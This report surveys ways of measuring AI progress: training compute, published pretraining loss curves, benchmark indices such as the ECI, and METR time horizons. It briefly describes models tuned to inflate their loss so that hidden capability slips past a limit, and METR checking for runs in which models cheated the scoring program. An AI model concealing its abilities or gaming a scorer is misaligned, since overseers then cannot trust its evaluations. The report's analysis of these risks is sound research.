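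Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Labs need it to test new algorithms, generate training data and run reinforcement learning, and a finished model's training compute total leaves out most of that work. Some smaller Claude models may also have benefited from larger ones. Nesov suspects that Anthropic partly distilled Opus 4.8 from the model behind Mythos 5. If so, the total for Opus 4.8 would understate the compute needed to create it.

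Forecasters can predict training compute with some confidence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, count compute trends among the few inputs with real predictive value, because they follow from the economics of hardware. Predicting capability from compute is now less reliable. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that as research becomes more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on a single model.

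Anthropic has delayed its next big pretraining run to January 2027. Nesov guesses that the run will use about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, 15 times the level that most of the 2026 models stayed below. If that is roughly right, Anthropic still seems to expect a larger run to produce a better model.

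## Is pretraining loss a better yardstick than compute?

Unlike training compute, which is an input, pretraining loss measures the result of the first stage of training, so it reflects better data and algorithms as well as bigger training runs. It also has practical advantages over most benchmarks. A lab can measure loss on the same text for every model it has trained, and Lorica notes that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

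Labs rarely publish their pretraining losses, but OpenAI did on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic did on 4 December. As a result, outsiders can now see how closely loss has tracked capability at two leading developers.

### What log-perplexity means

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and gives a probability to every possible next token. The tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate", does the same for each of the other tokens, and averages the negative logarithms:

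L = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>n</sub>) / n

Here n is the number of tokens, and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to the i-th token based on the tokens before it. L is the loss, also called log-perplexity, so perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>. A model that predicted every token with probability 1 would have a loss of 0.

On OpenAI's test, GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91, and one of the company's 2026 models reached about 0.76. These correspond to perplexities of e<sup>0.91</sup> = 2.48 and e<sup>0.76</sup> = 2.14, so GPT-4's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 2.48 equally likely tokens, and the newer model's to a choice among 2.14. The typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct token rose from 40% to 47%.

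This small gain per token compounds over a long text because the probabilities of the tokens multiply. For a typical 100-token passage, the newer model gives the correct sequence a probability about three million times as high as GPT-4 does. Better prediction also allows better compression, because a program can give shorter codes to likelier tokens. GPT-4's predictions would compress the test text to 1.31 bits per token and the newer model's to 1.10, making the file 16% smaller.

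These loss values depend heavily on the text. OpenAI measures loss on code, which is more repetitive than ordinary prose, so 0.91 is not comparable to the 1.94 that the scaling law predicts for Chinchilla on general text.

### What OpenAI published

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict a very large body of data. On this view, progress in training better predictors is the key to understanding progress in AI. Pachocki proposed perplexity as a common measure for all developers and published OpenAI's results, even though they help competitors see where the company stands.

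The figures cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, and OpenAI took the test text from its internal source code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, which Pachocki associates with fluent conversation and the first ChatGPT. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

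Pachocki matched these abilities to loss values after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Forecasters therefore have reason to watch the 0.68 to 0.70 range closely, but they can't tell from it what the models will be able to do.

The curve also has a long flat stretch. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. GPT-4.5 did better than either, but GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5. Over part of the same period, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length. Judged by loss alone, OpenAI made almost no progress between early 2023 and late 2025, although it introduced reasoning models in that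 time.

Part of the reason, as Pachocki acknowledges, is that step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity. Perplexity measures the model's immediate guess at each token, so it doesn't capture what the model could work out with more time.

### The break in early 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026 to OpenAI's figures for METR. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the later rate and almost three years at the earlier one.

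The sevenfold figure depends on how METR fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from four to ten times. The baseline also combines an early decline with the flat years that followed, and those flat years account for most of the contrast. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5, in 2022, and GPT-4, in March 2023, or at least 0.06 a year. The 2026 slope is at most about two and a half times as steep as that.

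In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) thinks those flat years explain the break. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and scaled up quickly with computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to know this is right, but calls it the explanation to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

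A rough calculation supports gw. Under the scaling law in the previous section, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above its floor, E. If that rule holds for OpenAI's code, each slope implies a yearly growth rate in effective compute. Nobody knows the floor, so the table uses three possible values, each with a starting loss of 0.90.

| Assumed floor | Growth implied by a fall of 0.022 a year | Growth implied by a fall of 0.156 a year |
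|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold | 7-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 24-fold |
| 0.6 | 1.6-fold | 110-fold |

Industry-wide, effective compute grows by an estimated 12- to 24-fold a year. The earlier slope is far below that whichever of these floors is used, so 2023 to 2025 may have been the unusual period, when OpenAI's base models improved much less than its resources allowed. The later slope could be close to the industry rate or far above it, depending on the floor.

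If OpenAI was mostly catching up, a forecaster shouldn't extend the 2026 slope very far. A fall from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 in about October 2026 averages 0.04 a year, roughly a quarter of the recent pace.

Anthropic's loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to three internal models from August, September and November 2026, offers a partial check. 机器之心 reports a large drop in loss for the November model. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was almost flat. This suggests that much of the sharp break is specific to OpenAI, but a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic seems to have sped up too.

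Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Such a plot would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better data and algorithms, which a plot against release dates can't do.

The capability indices don't show a matching break either. METR found none in early 2026 in Epoch AI's index or its own METR Capability Index. The forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) dates the speed-up in OpenAI's index scores to 2024 and a similar one in Anthropic's to late 2025. At OpenAI, improvement in capability therefore sped up more than a year before improvement in loss did.

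Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR offered an explanation in a 5 December research note, a format METR says it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. They think models differ in two ways: how well they predict text, and how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. The indices let models write at length, so scores can rise because models gain more from the extra tokens, even if loss barely changes. OpenAI may have mainly improved that gain in 2024 and 2025, and text prediction in 2026. The note presents this only as a possibility, but it fits Pachocki's remark that reasoning doesn't lower perplexity.

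### Models with the same loss and different scores

In a reply to Pachocki on 4 December, Kaplan compared loss with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) give the same values.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
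| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same as the next two | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Almost the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost the same | 140 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points while pretraining loss changed by 0.002. The frontier advances 14 points a year, so the rise equals more than a year and a half of progress. The result doesn't depend on Anthropic's private benchmarks, since Epoch AI's public index gives o1 and o3 similar scores of 142.7 and 147.1.

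Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 illustrate the lower bound, because neither reasons at length before answering. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss and scored 10 points higher, as expected if better pretraining raises the level a model reaches with ordinary post-training. o3 shows why there is no upper bound. Its loss is practically the same as GPT-4o's, but reinforcement learning raised its score to 149, and no one could have predicted from loss alone where those gains would stop.

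Pretraining loss only tends to set a lower bound on capability, since a developer could post-train a good base model badly. The bound still matters for regulators because a low loss is good evidence that a model is highly capable or could easily become so. They can't conclude from a high loss that a model is weak.

Kaplan's examples come from 2024 and early 2025, when reinforcement learning was producing unusually large gains. They show that loss and capability don't always improve together, but not that this is typical. Anthropic's internal model from November 2026 improved sharply on both, according to 机器之心.

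### Comparing one lab with another

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so a lower number at one lab doesn't mean that lab has the better model. Kaplan says only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Even the shapes must be compared with care, because it is harder to reduce loss steeply on text that the models already predict almost as well as possible.

Loss is an average per token, so it also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a model's losses over a 300-token file add up to 270, for an average of 0.90. If a new tokenizer cuts the file into 250 longer tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the average rises to 1.08, making the model look 20% worse. Testers can avoid this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead.

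Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to need fewer tokens for the same text. If it needed 2% fewer, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.93 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be an improvement of about 0.025, which is more than a year's progress at METR's baseline slope. An uncorrected change could make part of the flat stretch look flatter than it was.

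OpenAI also says its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out. Sampling error is an unlikely cause because every model predicts the same text, so an unusually hard or easy sample would affect all of them. A bias that favours newer models is more plausible. For example, if much of the test code were recent and OpenAI's own models had helped write it, later models might predict it better for reasons unrelated to general ability.

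Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think an outside organisation could fairly easily build a common test set for all developers. That would solve most of these problems if the text stayed out of everyone's training data.

For now, a lab can track improvement in its own base models better with loss than with compute. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, calls perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because so much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently. Outsiders can try to estimate a closed model's training compute, but they know its loss only if the developer publishes it.

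### Should developers limit loss?

Kaplan supports sharing the data but objects to relying on loss for the common limits that Pachocki proposed. One reason to object, shown by the figures above, is that a falling loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of teaching models unintended behaviour. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would add limits based on finished models and on how much AI speeds up AI research.

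Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examine a simple version of this limit, in which developers train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They support it but prefer other ways of slowing down. They also think today's base models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher, so a limit on loss couldn't hold back progress for long by itself.

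Pretraining loss is easy to game in principle. Larsen and colleagues imagine a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z because it gives every token containing Z a probability of zero. Since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text would make the model's perplexity infinite. A subtler model could give a probability of one in a trillion to tokens that make up 0.5% of the text. This would raise its loss by up to 0.14, enough to make a model with a loss of 0.76 look almost like GPT-4.

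Larsen and colleagues expect that people would notice blatant cases. For less obvious cases, they suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to bring out any ability the developer has hidden. They admit that some cases would be hard to judge. A company might have good reasons to change its tokenizer, or to train its models to predict several tokens at once, and either change could alter the reported loss.

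Pachocki recognises two further weaknesses. Loss is only distantly related to the tests a developer would use to decide what to do, and its lowest possible value is unknown. Both make it hard to choose where to set a limit. This worries Larsen and colleagues less, because they think AI companies should slow down now whatever the exact number.

They worry more that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while a limit was in force. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a lab that waits a year could start its next run with three times the effective compute on the same chips. Capability could then jump when the limit ended or when one company broke it, and the unused methods could reach a developer outside the agreement through theft or a leak. Larsen and colleagues reply that nearly every way of slowing AI has some version of this problem, and that the delay is still worthwhile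 unless the harm from the later rush outweighs the benefit of the extra time. Pachocki's version would accumulate somewhat less unused progress than a limit on all capabilities, because developers could keep improving their models after pretraining.

They would favour the plan much more if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms. Even without that restriction, they would welcome the plan if a reasonable third party judged whether companies complied, but Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one.

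## What do benchmark scores and combined indices measure?

Benchmarks test the finished model, after reinforcement learning and with time to reason, so they come closer than pretraining loss to measuring what it can do. But each benchmark covers only a limited range of difficulty, which makes its scores a poor guide to the speed of progress.

### One benchmark, three different speeds

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. They stay near zero at first, climb steeply once models reach the level of the questions, then flatten when few questions remain unsolved. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

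Scores on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest section, rose through most of this curve in less than a year. The first three Tier 4 scores in the table come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and the last comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The final column gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Model | Release | FrontierMath Tier 4 | ECI |
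|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Below 10% | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | About 75% | 159 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 88% | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98% | 169 |

From one row to the next, the Tier 4 score rose by at least 13 percentage points a month, then about 8, then about 3. The ECI rose by roughly two points a month throughout, so someone watching only Tier 4 would see a sharp slowdown that the ECI does not show. The first Tier 4 jump is somewhat exaggerated because other companies had stronger models than Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Opus 4.5's score may also come from an older version of the test with many faulty questions.

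The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates how much information a benchmark score gives about capability at different score levels. If a model gets 50% on Tier 4, its ECI is probably within 0.75 points of 161.6. If it gets 95%, the estimate is 176, give or take 4. The curve relating score to ECI is about five times flatter at 95% than at 50%, so the same noise in the score produces about five times as much uncertainty about capability. The post warns against taking its exact curves too seriously, and GPT-6 Astra's result supports that caution because extending the curve to its score of 98% would give an ECI of about 181, 12 points above its actual ECI.

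### How to join benchmarks together

Ho and colleagues' answer to this problem was to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model at the same time. Their method resembles item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. It uses one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope α determines how steeply scores rise around that point. The more a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty, the lower its α.

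Take a benchmark with D = 150 and α = 0.15.

| Capability (C) | α(C − D) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 150 | 0 | 50% |
| 160 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 170 | 3 | 95% |

Each row adds ten points of capability, but the score rises by 32 percentage points twice and then by only 13.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on the same scale. Suppose a model scores 50% on this benchmark, so its capability is 150, and 18% on a harder benchmark with the same slope. The harder benchmark then has a difficulty of 160. If a newer model scores 50% on the harder benchmark, its capability is 160. The two models can be compared even if the newer one was never tested on the easier benchmark.

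Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so they left out models with three or fewer scores. On average, the fitted values explained 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. They got very similar results when they varied the minimum number of scores per model.

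The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The fit used no dates or training compute, so this steady rise was not assumed in advance. That is about 13 points a year on the ECI, close to the 14 that Epoch AI later found for reasoning models, though the two estimates cover different periods.

The method is weakest at the frontier. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most of the available scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. The method also uses each benchmark's average score instead of the answers to individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index without changing the questions.

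### The ECI and its relatives

The ECI is Epoch AI's regularly updated version of this method. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Before fitting the equation, Epoch AI adjusts scores for lucky guesses and known errors in the questions. If a model was tested at several settings, such as different amounts of reasoning, Epoch AI uses the highest score. The index therefore roughly reflects each model's best performance, however much reasoning that takes.

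The scale is fixed at two points: Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 on 9 November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169, as Epoch AI reported that week. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's best model on the index in October, scored 166.

A model's score can change after release because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive. Astra's score was 166 when Lee analysed its results in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and later rose to 169. That three-point increase equals more than two months of progress at the frontier's usual rate. Comparisons between models should therefore use scores from the same edition of the index.

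In November Epoch AI also began using Bayesian statistics, which let it estimate how likely one model is to be better than another. It estimated a 72% chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Fable 5.1. The switch changed scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

AECI, Anthropic's version, uses the same kind of equation with different data. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes about the organisation, AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few models have results on both the public and the internal tests, so the two sets of tests are only weakly linked, and AECI scores aren't directly comparable with ECI scores. The two indices do agree to within about two points for the seven older models that Kaplan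 listed, but this is weak evidence about Anthropic's newest models, for which the internal tests probably matter more.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines scores from about ten tests without estimating how difficult each test is, so its scale changes when the tests change. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 65 at its second-highest effort setting. Eight days later, using a new version of the index, it gave the same model 53 at its highest setting. The cost per task at the highest setting rose from $3.76 to $7.63 over the same period, which suggests that the new version has longer or harder tasks.

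Fable 5.2 scored 65 on this index in November. That is no improvement on Fable 5.1's score from 1 September, but it is 12 points above Fable 5.1's score from 9 September. The 9 September score is the better baseline, unless the tests changed again before November.

An advantage of the Artificial Analysis index is that it comes with the cost per task. Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53, but Astra cost less, at $3.26 per task. The ECI alone wouldn't show this difference.

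### What one point means

An ECI score means nothing by itself, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and a score of 160 isn't twice as good as 80. Differences between scores are meaningful because, under the equation, each additional point multiplies the expected odds of success on a given benchmark by the same amount, e<sup>α</sup>, where α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

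| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Effect of ten points on the odds | 2.2-fold | 8.2-fold |

In theory, a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this equality comes from the model's assumptions, as with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. I think this is correct, because an analyst could stretch the top of the scale, change the curve's formula to match, and predict exactly the same benchmark scores, so the data can't show which scale is right. The data support statements like "Fable 5.2 is better than Astra" more firmly than statements about which of two gains was larger.

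The general score can also hide differences between kinds of work. In Lee's analysis, Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164, and scored 170 on maths benchmarks alone. But when Lee used only software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, so the overall ranking would have misled a company choosing a model to write software.

### Contaminated and flawed tests

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data, so that the model can reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. If the slope is 0.15, a model that scores 95% because of contamination, when it would otherwise have scored 50%, looks 20 points more capable on that benchmark. In an index of ten equally weighted benchmarks, the error shrinks to about 2 points, or seven weeks of progress at the frontier. An index therefore reduces the error when a single test is contaminated,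 but not when all the tests are contaminated to the same degree.

Developers can also train a model for a benchmark without using any of its questions, for example by generating thousands of similar problems. This teaches the model something, though perhaps not much that carries over to other work. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt call this "training on the test task" and argue that it can explain why one family of models seems better than another. They propose training every model on the same relevant examples before comparing them, but outsiders can't easily do this with closed models. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the gap between open and closed models is larger than the ECI shows.

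Many benchmarks contain wrong answers or broken questions. An audit found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems (Backlist, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). In the original version of Tiers 1 to 3, 43% of the problems had errors. If a model gets no credit for those, its highest possible score is 57%, so a model that scores 50% has solved 88% of the sound problems and is well past halfway to saturation.

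Researchers at Stanford (2025) warn that such flaws can promote weaker models over stronger ones. In FrontierMath's case, the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, so the flaws mostly distorted estimates of how close models were to the ceiling. FrontierMath may not be typical. In October 2026, Epoch AI published reviews of eight other benchmarks. It verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

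### Tools, budgets and refusals

The same model can get different scores on the same questions depending on the test settings. The Decoder reports an Epoch AI analysis in which one model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.15, this range equals about 2.3 ECI points, or two months of progress. The effect is larger in tests of agents, where the model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs, changing the scaffold alone moved scores by up to 11 percentage points.

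If scaffolds improve over time, a benchmark's trend will include that improvement. This is appropriate for measuring what AI systems can do, but an estimate of the gain from a new training method should hold scaffolds fixed. The same applies to inference compute. Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5 in the Artificial Analysis tests, so some of its improvement probably came from generating more tokens.

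Safety restrictions can also affect benchmark scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Fable 5 refused some test prompts, and that testers could count a refusal as a failure or send the prompt to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded this fallback to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks. Both methods reflect what a customer gets, but either could understate Fable 5's own capabilities.

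### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

Psychologists say a test has "construct validity" if it measures what it is supposed to measure. In the Oxford Internet Institute's 2025 project *Measuring what matters*, Andrew Bean and colleagues assessed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. About half of the benchmarks tested abstract qualities such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness" without a clear, uncontested definition. Only about half came with an argument for their validity. 38% reused material from existing tests, which increases the risk of contamination. Few of the studies tested statistically whether differences between models could be due to chance.

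These faults matter less for a combined index, because its tests only have to reflect general capability in some way. The overlap that Desai and colleagues found between reasoning and knowledge tests matters less for the same reason.

There is good evidence that different benchmarks measure something in common. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is why Ho and colleagues could predict most scores from a single number. They also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham that found two main patterns in the scores. The first was close to general capability. The second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and maths, a profile common among Claude models at the time.

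High correlations between benchmark scores don't prove that the benchmarks measure the same ability, because most abilities of AI models have improved over time. Children's height and vocabulary are also correlated, since both increase with age, but they are different things. A stricter test checks whether scores still agree among models released at about the same time. For Astra and Fable 5.1, the scores agree only partly. Both models are near the top in maths and software, but which of the two ranks higher varies.

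The choice of benchmarks therefore still matters. Ho and colleagues suspect their selection favoured maths and reasoning. The ECI now includes tests of office work, computer use and freelance jobs, but about 17 of its 59 benchmarks test maths or programming, judging by their names. Developers can easily use reinforcement learning in those fields because they can check answers automatically. If models improve faster there than elsewhere, the ECI will overstate the pace of progress in work that is harder to check.

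### What happens when the tests run out

Combining benchmarks into an index extends the range of capability they can measure, but only while some of the tests are still hard. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says most tests stay hard for one to three years. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustment, to get an ECI score, so the index could not rate a model that scored above 90% on everything.

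Perfect scores are already a problem because, under the equation, a model could score exactly 100% only if its capability were infinite. Epoch AI therefore counts 100% as 99.9%. Counting it as 99% instead would lower the capability implied by a perfect score on a benchmark with a slope of 0.15 by 15 points. Scores on other benchmarks reduce the effect, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) argues that the choice matters for the new version of the index. It is most likely to matter for the best models, such as Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test that is part of the ECI.

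Harder tests are possible. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, models rebuild existing programs from scratch, sometimes over several weeks. Epoch AI reported that the best model scored 56% in July 2026. EBR-bench tests whether models learn from experience by having them play a complex board game repeatedly, and at that time they showed little sign of it. Such tests are expensive. Testers who want to know how long people need for 50 tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting every task, must pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work, and models may well improve before that work is finished.

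### Counting solved problems

Unsolved mathematics problems have no answer key that could leak into training data, and they can be much harder than anything an examiner could write. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published by the forum user djbinder in December 2026, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, then checked when each was resolved. It found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when no more than four were resolved in any year.

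djbinder found no evidence that AI was mostly producing counterexamples, which can come from searching through many cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

The count is strong evidence that AI can do mathematics that people had tried and failed to do for decades, but it is much less useful for measuring the speed of progress. The yearly rate rose at least 70-fold, but this does not mean that AI's mathematical ability grew 70-fold. If many open problems have a difficulty of 150 on the scale used above, with a slope of 0.15, a model at 110 would solve one in 400 of them and a model at 150 would solve half, a 200-fold increase. Steady progress at the frontier's recent pace would produce that 40-point gain in about three years.

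The rate will also fall at some point for reasons unrelated to capability, because each problem can be solved only once and the easier ones will tend to be solved first. If 68 problems remain and most are far harder than those already solved, better models could solve fewer problems in the next six months. Frequent mentions suggest that a problem is important, but don't show how hard it is.

Developers also influence the timing. OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts in one day, though its model's abilities had developed over a longer period. The number of solutions also depends on how many problems a lab tries and how much compute it uses on each. A better measure would be to give several models the same unsolved problems at the same time, with the same budget, and publish all the results, including failures. The next round would need new problems, since later models could have seen the solutions,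 and someone would have to judge whether they were as hard as the old ones.

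## What does the length of tasks AI can complete tell us?

METR's time horizon measures capability in hours of skilled human work, which are easier to picture than points on the ECI. METR's regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR measures a time horizon

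*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script from their names. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, writing a script to convert data between formats takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a financial program with custom code for graphics chips takes 8 hours. Software scores every task.

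METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If METR has no usable times for a task, a researcher estimates its length.

The model then attempts each task several times, using software that lets it run code and other tools. Reviewers check for runs in which it cheated the scoring program. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

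p / (1 − p) = (h / t)<sup>β</sup>

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its attempts at half-hour tasks and 20% of its attempts at 8-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 on the short tasks and 1/4 on the long ones. The odds fall 16-fold as the length rises 16-fold, so β is 1, and the model has a 50% chance of success at 2 hours.

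| Task length | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1/4 | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. Its chance of success can still vary widely among 2-hour tasks. For example, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

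### How fast the horizon has grown

The original doubling time of seven months comes from Kwa and colleagues, who measured a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Extending the trend, they expected AI to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

Growth has been faster since then. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the set to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take at least 8 hours, from 14 to 31. On the new set, the doubling time for models since 2023 was 131 days, compared with 165 on the old one. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* used 3.5 months as the recent doubling time, midway between estimates of three and four months.

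The newest measurement comes from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

If the doubling time is d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2<sup>12/d</sup> a year.

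| Doubling time | Yearly growth | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | Original tasks, models from 2019 to 2025 |
| 131 days | 7-fold | Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 |
| 4 months | 8-fold | Possible faster pace in 2024, original tasks |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | November 2026 update |
| 3.5 months (about 105 days) | 11-fold | Midpoint of two estimates for recent models |
| 89 days | 17-fold | Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 |

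These differences affect forecasts. Going from tasks that take a 40-hour week to tasks that take a 167-hour month requires about two doublings, which would take seven months at the November pace and more than fourteen at the original one.

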